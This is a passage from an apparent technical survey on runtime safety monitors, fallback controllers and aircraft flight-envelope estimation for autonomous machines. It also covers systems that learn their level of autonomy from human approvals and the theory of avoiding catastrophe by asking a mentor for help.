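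Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance, or the system can simulate the backup manoeuvre from its current state while it runs. Simulation works better for complicated systems and changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate the longer the manoeuvre takes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup controller in advance. In one case study, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands to groups of simulated F-16s, but the checks prevented every collision.

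### A proof tested on a real robot

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Simplex system built for a wheeled robot of the kind that might deliver parcels. The robot had to stay within one metre of its planned path. For each range of path curvature, the team calculated which combinations of sideways error and heading error the trusted steering controller could correct while keeping the robot within that limit. The calculation took about 100 minutes for each version of the controller.

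During use, the decision module estimates a range for how sharply the path ahead bends and keeps only the states that are recoverable for every curvature in that range. This gives the untrusted controller more freedom than using a single set of recoverable states for all possible bends. Every 0.05 seconds, the module predicts where the untrusted controller's command will take the robot and switches to the trusted controller if the predicted state is not recoverable.

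The team tested the switch by reversing the untrusted controller's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, looking one step ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The team then tried circular paths in a more realistic simulation that included wheel slip and sensor noise, and on the physical robot.

| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, realistic simulation | Largest deviation, physical robot |
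|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The simulation suggested that a look-ahead of half a second would be enough, but on the physical robot it was not. The proof was correct for its equations, but those equations left out wheel slip and the motors' response time. A longer look-ahead compensated by making the switch act sooner. The team found a sufficient value by experiment, so the proof does not cover it, and a heavier load or wetter pavement might require a longer one.

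In a final test on an urban route, the untrusted controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path in all three runs, and the trusted controller took over about once per run.

The decision module also has to finish its calculation before the next command is due. Over 81,749 decisions on the physical robot, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, well within the 50 milliseconds available. But the slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average, and Jäger and colleagues call for further analysis of the gap, since decisions outside the test could take even longer.

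### Planning for the loss of perception

A backup controller may need the same information as the main one. If a drone's camera system fails, a trusted controller that relies on the camera's position estimates will fail too. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, developed a method for this case. It is a form of model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. It works as follows:

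1. Engineers decide how large a perception error the system can tolerate in normal operation.
2. They define a recovery set, which contains states where the system can stay safe indefinitely without the perception system. For a drone, this might be resting on the ground in an open field.
3. At every step, the controller calculates a main plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same action. The fallback plan uses only the sensors that will still work, and it has to reach the recovery set despite the strongest expected wind and any tolerable perception error.
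4. If there is no alarm, the system carries out the shared first action and returns to step 3.
5. If there is an alarm, the system follows the rest of the last fallback plan, which it calculated before the alarm, and then stays in the recovery set.

Because the main plan and the fallback plan share their first action, the system can still follow the rest of the fallback plan after taking that action. If a main plan can't share its first action with a workable fallback, the controller has to choose a more cautious main plan.

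In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. The controller slowed the drone and kept a landing on the near side possible. It let the drone cross only after finding a plan that could reach the far side if the camera failed. A second drone looked for a fallback only after its camera had failed, and it came down on the road. The team gave the first drone a perfect alarm, so the simulation tested only the planning.

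### Setting the alarm for a stated risk

Sinha and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if the alarm sounds no later than the first intolerable perception error. The risk to the whole system therefore depends on how often the alarm sounds too late or not at all.

To control this risk, the team adapted the conformal ranking argument. They recorded trial runs in which they knew the system's true position. From each run with a perception fault, they took only the anomaly score at the first fault, which measures how strange the input looks. Using several scores from the same run would undermine the argument because those scores are closely related.

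Suppose the engineers have 99 such scores and want at most a 10% risk. They set the alarm to sound whenever a new score is above the ninth-lowest of the 99. By the ranking argument, the score at the next first fault has a 9% chance of being too low to trigger the alarm, which is just under the 10% limit.

A stricter target needs more recorded faults. For a target risk δ, the number of faults has to exceed 1/δ − 1, or the alarm can meet the target only by sounding all the time. A 10% target requires at least 10 faults and a 0.1% target at least 1,000. Recording 1,000 faults would take far more than 1,000 runs if faults are rare. If the faults in service are distributed differently from those in the trials, the limit on the risk also rises by the total variation distance between the two distributions.

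The team tested the complete method on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to follow a runway's centreline, much like TaxiNet. They trained its neural network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then ran it where rain or snow might begin partway along the runway. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The system could tolerate errors of 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading, and the aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline.

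After 100 calibration runs, the team made 900 test runs. The rate of missed alarms stayed below its limit at every setting tested, and there were almost no false alarms with targets as strict as 5%. With a 10% target, the aircraft never left the runway. Over 80% of the runs in which the aircraft braked would otherwise have failed.

The calibration and test runs used weather from the same source, so the experiment does not show how the alarm would perform in other conditions, such as a dust storm. The method also has no way to resume normal operation after a fallback, so an aircraft that stops in a brief shower stays stopped until someone intervenes.

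### Recalculating limits for a damaged aircraft

All these methods assume that engineers know how the machine responds to commands. If ice forms on an aircraft's wings, the recoverable set that engineers calculated for clean wings is too large. *On-Line Safe Flight Envelope Determination for Impaired Aircraft* (Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues) describes a NASA method that recalculates the limits in flight.

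The software first estimates the changed aircraft's lift and drag from its motion, and how uncertain those estimates are. It then finds the trim envelope, which is the set of combinations of speed and climb angle that the aircraft can hold steadily. For each combination, it calculates the engine thrust and the angle between the wing and the airflow that would balance the forces, and checks whether both are within their limits. A laptop checked 5,029 combinations in 21 milliseconds.

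In level flight, the lowest steady speed is approximately

V = √(2W / (ρSC))

where W is the aircraft's weight, ρ the density of the air, S the wing area and C the greatest lift coefficient the wing can reach before it stalls. The paper's figures for a simulated airliner at sea level give 53 m/s. If ice reduces lift by 20%, the minimum rises to 60 m/s. Ice can also make the wing stall at a smaller angle, and if that angle falls from 14.5 to 8 degrees as well, the minimum rises to about 70 m/s. A speed that was comfortable before the ice formed may now be below the stall.

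Turning reduces the margin further because some of the lift pulls the aircraft sideways. At 59 m/s the clean aircraft can bank at 35 degrees without stalling, but with a 20% loss of lift it can hardly bank at all.

Aircraft often leave the trim envelope briefly, for instance while slowing to land. The third stage therefore uses reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system can reach from a given set of states. It finds the states the aircraft can reach from steady flight within five seconds, and the states from which it can return to steady flight in the same time. The safe manoeuvring envelope contains the states that belong to both groups. The second group matters even if the aircraft could not have reached those states by itself, because a gust might push it into one and the pilot could still recover. The calculation assumes the least favourable lift and drag within their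 ranges of uncertainty.

The team also simulated a stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, stuck at an angle that pushed the nose up. The pilot has to hold the nose down with the elevator, a smaller movable surface with a limited range of movement. With the stabiliser stuck at 8 degrees, the highest speed for steady level flight fell from 135 to 100 m/s.

### Showing pilots the new limits

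The final stage marks the limits in amber and red on the pilots' displays of speed, climb rate and bank angle. In *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness*, Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues report tests with ten two-person airline crews in a full-motion simulator. Each crew flew the scenarios with the new displays and with standard ones, whose limits came from stored tables.

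In the icing scenario, six of the ten crews unknowingly exceeded the recalculated limits when they used the standard displays. They did not necessarily stall, because the limits included a two-degree buffer. With the new displays, crews extended the flaps at higher speeds and kept larger margins on average, and the difference was statistically significant. The new displays also predicted the aircraft's path and warned of coming conflicts, so the limits may not account for all of the improvement.

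The results with the stuck stabiliser were less clear. Crews had to abandon a landing and climb away, which pushed the elevator towards its limit. With the new displays, six crews kept a larger elevator margin than before, three kept a smaller one, and one crew's margin barely changed. Only a few participants understood why the speed limit had dropped, and one crew thought the new limits were a software error. The researchers had not explained the scenarios because they wanted to see whether the displays were intuitive.

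The elevator sometimes reached its limit while speed and climb rate were still within theirs. One likely reason is that the software calculated the limits for steady flight, whereas an abandoned landing involves rapid changes in thrust and angle. The method also assumes the stalling angle is known. In the icing example, updating the lift but not this angle would give a minimum speed about 10 m/s too low. Measuring the angle directly would mean flying close to a stall, which the method is supposed to prevent.

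In the simulator version, estimating the aircraft's properties took about 20 milliseconds, the trim envelope 80 milliseconds and the manoeuvring envelope two seconds. Two seconds is short compared with the time ice takes to build up, but it is a long delay when damage is sudden, because an aircraft can fall far in that time. The F-16 over Arizona fell about 1,800 feet every two seconds of its dive.

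### Narrowing the ODD after a fault

A driverless car can treat a broken component in a similar way. In a University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell (2018) proposes that the car keep a working copy of its ODD and narrow it when its capabilities decline. The car can then adapt to what it has lost instead of stopping for every fault. For example, if its long-range radar fails, it might rule out motorways but continue on slow streets. Colwell implemented the design on the university's research vehicle as a proof of concept.

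Narrowing the ODD helps only if the car detects the fault and someone has worked out beforehand what each component is needed for. Two faults together may also rule out conditions that neither rules out alone, as the wet floor and the scratched scanner did for the hospital robot.

A system may also be outside its new limits as soon as they change. Suppose the hospital robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s on a wet floor when its scanner's range drops from 3 metres to 1.5 metres. It is already going too fast, and anyone who comes into range before it slows down is in danger. To avoid this, the robot would have to drive more slowly while the scanner still had its full range. Fallback-Safe MPC uses the same precaution against losing the camera.

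### Dangerous fallbacks

The requirements for Auto GCAS were, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues write that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Auto GCAS must not act during a landing or while the aircraft is refuelling in the air. It must also stay off if a component it depends on has failed, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. One pilot thought a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

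For a car, the usual fallback is to stop, and how dangerous that is depends on where it stops. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) identifies two ways an automated vehicle can stop in its own lane. The driving system may stop the car as a planned fallback, or it may be disabled, for instance by a loss of backup power, so that a cruder mechanism has to stop the car. In the second case, the car cannot look for a safer place to stop.

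Frequent false alarms can make a risky fallback worse than having none. Only 2 in 100 alarms from the monitor described earlier were true. If ignoring a true alarm leads to an injury 1% of the time, responding to 100 alarms prevents 0.02 injuries on average. If the response is to stop in a fast lane, and each stop has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an injury, 100 stops cause 0.1 injuries on average, five times as many as they prevent. The monitor would be worth having in a hospital corridor if each stop there had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an injury, because 100 stops would then cause only 0.001.

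Given these figures, it seems better to use a mild response, such as slowing down, for doubtful alarms and to reserve a hard stop for strong evidence. When a system has several escape manoeuvres, designers often let it wait to act until only one would still work. This avoids needless interventions but leaves little margin for model errors like the one that took Jäger and colleagues' robot 11 metres off its path.

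### Many fallbacks at once

A recoverable set calculated for one machine usually assumes that the others are working normally. That assumption fails when a shared cause, such as a network outage or a faulty software update, triggers the same fallback across a whole fleet.

Suppose two robots work in a narrow hospital corridor, and each stops for five minutes at a random time during a ten-hour day. Staff can push a bed past one stopped robot but not past two. If the stops are independent, both robots are stopped at the same time for an average of 2.5 seconds a day. Now suppose the wireless network fails for 20 minutes once a month, and both robots stop when they lose contact. This adds an average of 40 seconds a day, but it comes as one 20-minute blockage each month, which is long enough to delay emergency care.

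The machines may also need the same safe place at the same time. A field where one drone can land safely is not safe for twenty landing at once without working cameras. Planners can reserve a separate landing or stopping place for each machine and limit the number in service to the number of places. Fallbacks that work without the network also help, because a robot that can still drive itself into an alcove during an outage does not block the corridor.

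## What can a system learn about its limits by asking for help?

When a robot stops at the edge of a wet corridor and calls a porter, it completes the delivery and gains some evidence about its limits. The porter may wave it through, refuse to let it cross, or push it across by hand. A system that records these responses can learn when people let it act alone.

### Levels of autonomy

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns about its limits by asking for help. The paper's main example has four levels of autonomy, and each level gives a person different ways to respond.

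| Level | What happens | Responses the system can receive |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | A person does the job | None |
| Verified | The system asks first and acts only with approval | Approval or refusal |
| Supervised | The system acts while a person watches, ready to take over | Override or silence |
| Unsupervised | The system acts alone | None |

A competence-aware system plans with three models. The domain model describes the effects and costs of its actions. The autonomy model lists the levels of autonomy allowed for each action in each situation, and could, for example, exclude unsupervised driving near a school if a law forbids it. The feedback model predicts how the person will respond and assigns a cost to their time. The system updates these predictions after each response, then looks for the plan with the lowest total cost, choosing a level of autonomy for every action. A delivery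 robot may therefore take a longer route to avoid a door it would need help to open.

In a later simulation, from *Competence-Aware Systems* (2022), Basich, Svegliato and colleagues set a cost of 10 units for having a person take over a job from the start. Supervision costs 1 unit, plus 10 if the person overrides the system. Supervision therefore costs 1.5 units on average if the person overrides the system 5% of the time, and 10.5 if they override it 95% of the time. In the second case, having the person do the job from the start costs less.

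Unsupervised action requires nothing from the person, so on these figures the system would always choose it. Risks that the designers have already written into the domain model can prevent this, and so can the person by refusing permission. The system may not try a new level until a person agrees, a rule that Basich and colleagues call gated exploration. It can also move only one level at a time, for example from verified to supervised.

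### Competence and convergence

Basich and colleagues define a system's competence as the cheapest level of autonomy for a given action in a given situation, assuming perfect knowledge of how the person responds:

χ(s, a) = the level l that minimises q(s, a, l; λ)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and λ gives the true probabilities of the person's responses. The quantity q is the expected cost of finishing the task if the system takes action a at level l now and follows the best plan afterwards.

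This definition covers the person and the machine together. Basich and colleagues say the system is only as competent as the person believes it to be. If a nurse wrongly believes that the hospital robot can't open a certain door, the robot's competence at that door is low, however well it could open the door.

They prove that the system will eventually use the right level everywhere, in the sense of this definition, under four conditions:

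- The person gives the same answer to the same question, apart from a small rate of error.
- The probabilities of the person's responses do not change, or at least settle down.
- Every combination of situation and action keeps coming up.
- A chain of neighbouring levels, all of which the person would allow, leads from the starting level to the best one.

The last condition can fail for practical reasons. Suppose the robot starts at the verified level and could safely work unsupervised, but the ward has nobody free to watch it. It can't pass through the supervised level, so it asks for approval indefinitely.

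The 2022 paper also proves that gated exploration keeps the system within the levels the person would allow, if it starts with only those levels. The proof doesn't rule out harm, because the person may allow too much.

### Tests with simulated helpers

In the 2020 experiments, a simulated robot delivered packages around a campus. It had to cross roads with varying traffic and go through doors whose colours meant different things in different buildings. At first, it had to either get approval before acting at a door or crossing, or leave the job to a person. The table shows how its behaviour changed when it repeated one delivery.

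| Share of actions at each level | Start | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Person does the job | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |

By delivery 150, after about 275 responses, the robot was using the best level in almost all of the situations it could still meet on its route, and in about 90% of all situations on the map. When the start and destination varied at random, the robot needed about 450 deliveries and 375 responses to come close to 100% across the whole map.

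In a second simulation, a car was stuck behind an obstacle on a road with one lane in each direction. To pass, it had to enter the oncoming lane, where it might meet traffic it couldn't see beforehand. The car learned the best level in almost 90% of situations from fewer than 60 responses. The remaining situations came up rarely or never, so it had little or no evidence about them.

These small numbers of questions produced a useful gain in independence. But the score measures how well the system matched a simulated person's preferences, so it doesn't show whether those preferences were safe. The helpers were also unusually reliable.

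Basich and colleagues later varied the helper's consistency in a simulation of driving around Amherst, Massachusetts. Three helpers gave the correct response 80%, 90% and 100% of the time, and a fourth started at 60% and improved by ten percentage points with each trip. With all four, the system reached the best level in every situation it could meet, but it needed roughly twice as many responses from the 80% helper as from the more consistent ones. It also learned to avoid the busy town centre, where it would have needed more help.

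### Finding what the system leaves out

A person's sensible answers can look random to a system that doesn't record what the person is responding to. Suppose a robot can push doors open but can't pull them. A nurse approves every push door and refuses every pull door, but the robot records only "closed door". From its records, the robot can tell that the nurse approves about half of its requests, but it can't predict which ones.

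Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, use this apparent randomness as a clue. Their method assumes that the robot's sensors already supply more features than its planning model uses, and it searches the unused ones for an explanation:

1. The system finds an action in some situation for which it cannot predict any response with confidence, despite having at least 30 records.
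2. It sets aside a quarter of all its feedback records for testing.
3. In the other records, it looks for the unused feature that correlates most strongly with the person's responses in that situation.
4. It adds this feature to the feedback model and fits the model again.
5. It keeps the feature if the new model predicts the test records sufficiently better than the old one did.

The team tried this on the campus map. The robot initially recorded only the traffic at crossings and whether doors were open or closed. The simulated person also considered visibility at crossings, the size of each door, and whether it was push or pull. To make the search harder, the team added misleading features, such as a door colour that always matched door size in one building. The team also made 5% of the responses random.

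With varied deliveries, the improved robot found the features that mattered, ignored the misleading ones and learned to use the best level in nearly every situation. The standard version improved by only a few percentage points. With one fixed delivery, even the improved robot failed to find the missing feature for crossings. It used only one crossing, where visibility never changed, so it had no records from different visibility conditions to compare.

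Real drivers appear to be harder to model. Basich and colleagues studied when two safety drivers overrode a prototype autonomous car, correlating three kinds of override with eleven features that the car's model used. The strongest correlation was 0.40 for one driver and 0.55 for the other, and the two drivers responded to different features. The car's expert-designed model therefore explained only part of either driver's behaviour, and a model of one driver would have fitted the other poorly.

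This method finds features itself, whereas engineers had to add the skid marks by hand when they refined TaxiNet's monitor, as described earlier. However, it can only find features that the sensors record. For example, a robot without a moisture sensor cannot find in its data the reason a porter stops it on a wet floor.

### When one error is irreversible

A competence-aware system may need several responses in each situation, and some may override actions that have already begun to go wrong. That is acceptable if the worst result is a dented door. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies what a learning system can guarantee when a single error may be irreparable.

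In their model, an agent faces a series of T situations. In each one it either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μₜ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is then the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

A robot with a 0.1% chance of causing an irreparable injury on each delivery has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 deliveries without causing one.

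The agent never observes these probabilities, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe has happened. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues define the agent's regret as the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They want both the regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

Learning theory usually requires only that the average loss per step approach zero, which is an easier goal. An agent could meet that goal and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, if each of T steps adds a risk of 1/√T, the average added risk per step approaches zero as T grows, but the risks add up to √T.

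A system needs some outside source of knowledge. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent can't tell which is which without trying one, and after that it can't go back.

A mentor's advice also has to be useful in more than one exact situation, since a robot in a real building never meets the same situation twice. Both papers therefore assume local generalization, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

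|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, d is the distance between two situations, and L limits how quickly advice loses its value as that distance grows. Like SafeOpt's smoothness limit, L rules out sudden jumps, but it applies to using advice from one situation in another. Suppose a nurse advises the robot to proceed when 30% of a corridor's width is blocked. If L is 0.01, following that advice when 35% is blocked adds at most 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, to the chance of catastrophe.

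### Why occasional questions may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with a mentor and local generalization, an agent must in general keep asking for help to avoid catastrophe. If the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows L and sees the full list of situations in advance.

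The proof uses an example in which each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. This range is divided into equal sections, and in each section one action is perfectly safe. The safe action varies unpredictably from section to section, so advice about one section reveals nothing about the next. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle.

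Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections receive no advice. The agent has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time, which adds up to roughly 450,000 wrong decisions. Each wrong decision carries at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, and the average is 1 in 40,000. Over all of them, the agent has only about 1 chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

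The number of sections has to be matched to the number of questions. With far fewer sections, the agent could ask about nearly all of them. With far more, each wrong decision would do so little harm that the total harm would stay small.

Few real jobs resemble this worst case. A nurse who stops the robot when 40% of a corridor is blocked won't usually let it through at 41% and stop it again at 42%. But the theorem shows that a mentor and smoothly varying risks are not enough for a guarantee. The mentor's advice also has to follow a pattern the agent can learn.

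### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues also prove a positive result for mentors whose advice follows such a pattern. The mentor's policy must belong to a class of rules that the agent knows in advance and that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "wait if more than a certain share of the corridor is blocked" have a VC dimension of 1. No such rule makes the robot wait when 20% is blocked and proceed when 60% is blocked, so the class can't produce every combination for two situations.

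A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are reasonably spread out. If an opponent can choose each situation exactly, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure of simplicity. Even the waiting rules fail this test if the blocked share can take any value between 0 and 1. Local generalization is also necessary, because without it a single departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal.

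The agent's basic strategy is an algorithm called Hedge, which gives every rule in the class a weight. At random moments the agent asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the rules that would have led to a different action. At other times it picks a rule at random, favouring those with high weights. Before taking the action given by that rule, it searches its records for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none close enough, it asks the mentor and records the answer.

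Suppose the hospital robot decides whether to proceed or wait based on the share of the corridor that is blocked, and counts a record as close if its share is within 0.1 of the current one. If we ignore the random questions, the robot's first five deliveries might go as follows.

| Delivery | Share blocked | Proposed action | Closest record of that action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | Proceed | None | Asks, and the nurse advises it to proceed |
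| 2 | 0.26 | Proceed | 0.20 | Proceeds alone |
| 3 | 0.45 | Proceed | 0.20 | Asks, and the nurse advises it to wait |
| 4 | 0.47 | Proceed | 0.20 | Asks, and the nurse advises it to wait |
| 5 | 0.50 | Wait | 0.47 | Waits alone |

On delivery 4, the robot already has a record at 0.45, but the nurse chose to wait that time. The record doesn't support proceeding, so the robot asks again.

Hedge limits how often the agent's choice differs from the mentor's, and the search for a close record limits the harm from each difference. If L is 0.01 and the largest permitted distance is 0.1, a wrong choice adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, so ten wrong choices would add at most about 0.01.

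The longer the agent will operate, the less added risk it can allow at each step, so its records must be closer to the current situation. With one measured quantity, the algorithm sets the permitted distance for T decisions at T^(−2/3), which is 0.01 for a thousand decisions and 0.0001 for a million. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the nurse's own policy has a 5% chance of injuring someone, the robot's risk approaches 5%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

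### Actions that change what comes next

The 2024 guarantee covers only whether an agent avoids catastrophe, not whether it gets work done. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended it to agents that also have to earn rewards, in a world where actions may permanently change which situations the agent can reach.

Some earlier guarantees compared an agent's performance with the best it could still do from wherever it had ended up. By that standard, a robot that rolls down a ramp it can't climb has no further regret, because every action in the basement is equally useless. The 2025 model instead compares separate runs by the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, so the robot's regret includes every delivery the mentor would have gone on to make.

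Under local generalization and the same kinds of conditions on the mentor's policy, the team proves that the average reward lost per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero. The agent never observes the probabilities μₜ, so the earlier guarantee holds for every set of probabilities that satisfies local generalization. The proof uses a set to measure how far the agent's path drifts from the mentor's. If that drift reduces reward by at most R at any step, the total loss over T steps is at most about T × R, and R shrinks as T grows.

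Any learning algorithm that performs well when all errors are recoverable can also replace Hedge in the proof, provided the agent still asks for help when it has no record of a similar situation.

The number of questions depends heavily on n, the number of quantities that describe a situation. It grows in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 result and to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the 2025 result. The table sets T to a million steps and ignores constants and logarithms, so it shows how the number of questions grows with n but doesn't predict the actual number.

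| Quantities describing a situation | Steps with a question (2024) | Steps with a question (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

A robot that needs ten quantities to describe a corridor would still ask for help on about half of its million steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely better than asking at every step when the number of quantities is large, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting with a set of recorded advice, so that the agent doesn't have to ask about the whole range of situations.

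*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that does not need to measure distances. Its actual rewards are always between 0 and 1, but its model allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is now a large number that the designers choose. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new plan and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below. If L is 100 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1 at every step, it hands over control once it assigns a probability of about 2% to its reward falling permanently to −100.

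The mentor also takes over at random for short periods. The chance of one beginning is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time. They also prove that the agent's own planning never causes a new kind of event before a mentor has, if a simple enough computer program could recognise the event. The agent could still be the first to cause a harmful event that only a long program could recognise. The design is a theoretical model for now, because it builds on AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run exactly.

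*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an agent that has no mentor and can only act or abstain, when a single action may do arbitrarily great harm. A cautious algorithm keeps the agent's average regret per step close to zero over a long period, as long as the situations keep coming from the same distribution. The hospital robot would lose that protection if the hospital opened a new wing that changed the situations it faced.

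### Tired, slow and mistaken helpers

All of these methods except abstention depend on the person who answers. The mathematical models treat that person as a fixed source of advice. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that people get tired after repeatedly taking control and frustrated when a system keeps switching between levels. Their model can vary the penalty it assigns to help according to the level the system used just before, but it doesn't track the person's state over a whole shift.

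Delay matters most during supervision, because a supervisor has to notice danger in time to stop it. When the hospital robot is moving at full speed on the wet floor, a one-second delay makes its stopping distance longer than the new scanner's range, so a porter who takes a second to react to the scanner's display would stop it too late. In the simulation of the blocked road, Basich and colleagues left out the verified level because asking for approval before every action could itself be dangerous when conditions change from second to second.

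A mentor who makes the decision before the system acts has an easier task. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that such a mentor needs to know only one safe action and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. But this works only if the system asks while there is still time to wait.

The absence of an override is also hard to interpret. A competence-aware system treats it as a sign that the supervisor was content, but a porter looking at a phone produces the same record as one who watched carefully and saw no problem. If the porter's attention falls over a night shift, the system could mistake the fewer overrides for improvement in its own competence, and might ask to work unsupervised just when its evidence is weakest.

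Random mistakes mainly slow learning, as the test with the 80% helper suggests. Systematic mistakes are more serious because they are consistent. If a nurse always misjudges a certain corner, a competence-aware system converges on the wrong level with growing confidence.

In the method of Plaut and colleagues, the agent can reuse a mentor's wrong answer in similar situations. If the nurse in the example above had mistakenly advised the robot to proceed at 0.45, the robot could have proceeded without asking anywhere between 0.35 and 0.55. For one quantity, the 2025 formula gives 3% of a million steps, or 30,000 requests for help. A mentor who errs once in a thousand answers would make about 30 errors in that many requests. The theorems don't count these errors as failures by the agent, because they judge it against the mentor's own policy, but the errors could still injure a patient.

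### Approval that reflects trust

People also approve or refuse for reasons unrelated to what the system can do. Basich and colleagues invented passengers with different temperaments to test their search for missing features in simulated driving. A cautious passenger took over in bad weather, although the weather didn't affect the simulated car's performance. A conscientious one took over when the car was holding up traffic, and a rushed one took over when the car waited too long.

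The search worked well in these tests. On the blocked road, after fewer than 50 responses from each passenger, the system was using the best level in all or nearly all of the situations it met. However, it had learned only when each passenger became uncomfortable. A limit learned from the rushed passenger would reflect how long they were willing to wait, which has little to do with when it is safe to pull out.

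That may be acceptable for a passenger's comfort, and a system that is too cautious does little harm. Excessive trust is more dangerous. Suppose a nurse watches the robot make 200 crossings of a lobby without injuring anyone, then lets it cross unsupervised. A robot that injures someone once in 1,000 crossings would have an 82% chance of passing that test. The model then treats the nurse's permission as further evidence of the robot's competence, although it adds no information beyond the 200 crossings. The same problem arises when users grow accustomed to a software agent and approve its requests more readily.

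Basich and colleagues assume that the person understands the system well enough to stop it from attempting anything it can't do. They suggest a training period at the start and shared criteria for approval. In earlier work on missing features, they also mention letting people signal that they don't know. This seems especially useful, since a person who can only approve or refuse can't show whether they know the answer or are guessing.

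### Situations that look alike

To be safe, a system that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations must be able to recognize them. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across. The risk of cancer is normally about the same for both. If it rose sharply at 3 mm, a system that compared only sizes would wrongly apply advice about one spot to the other. They argue that a better description would place the two cases far apart, and that the system only needs to be able to measure the distance. But their proof assumes that it measures this distance perfectly, which they compare to a perfect out-of-distribution detector. The detectors described earlier are far from perfect.

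For a robot without a moisture sensor, the distance between a wet corridor and the same corridor when dry can be zero. Advice from a dry morning then appears to apply exactly on a wet afternoon. If the nurse gives different answers on the two occasions, the contradiction is a sign that the robot is missing something, and a designer could use it to start a search for the missing feature. The theorems of Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's answer depends only on what the agent observes, which rules out such contradictions. A contradiction therefore also shows that the guarantee no longer applies.

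A rare danger may produce too few contradictory answers for the robot to notice. Suppose the corridor is wet on one crossing in 50, and the nurse approves every dry crossing and refuses every wet one, so the robot sees 98% approval. If it expects people to answer wrongly 5% of the time, as they did in the campus simulation, it will treat the refusals as noise and never search for an explanation. It may then ask for permission to cross unsupervised, and the nurse will have to give one answer covering both wet and dry floors.

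If the nurse agrees, the contradictions stop as well, because an unsupervised robot receives no responses. Basich and colleagues observed this in their simulated car, which stopped receiving information from people once it had learned to pass the obstacle alone. A competence-aware system could therefore miss a later change, such as worn brakes, in the places where it has the most freedom. The random questions in Plaut and colleagues' algorithms provide some protection, for the same reason as the random referrals described earlier. A hospital could copy this by having a porter watch a small random share of the robot's otherwise unsupervised crossings.

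## How much trouble-free operation justifies a wider limit?

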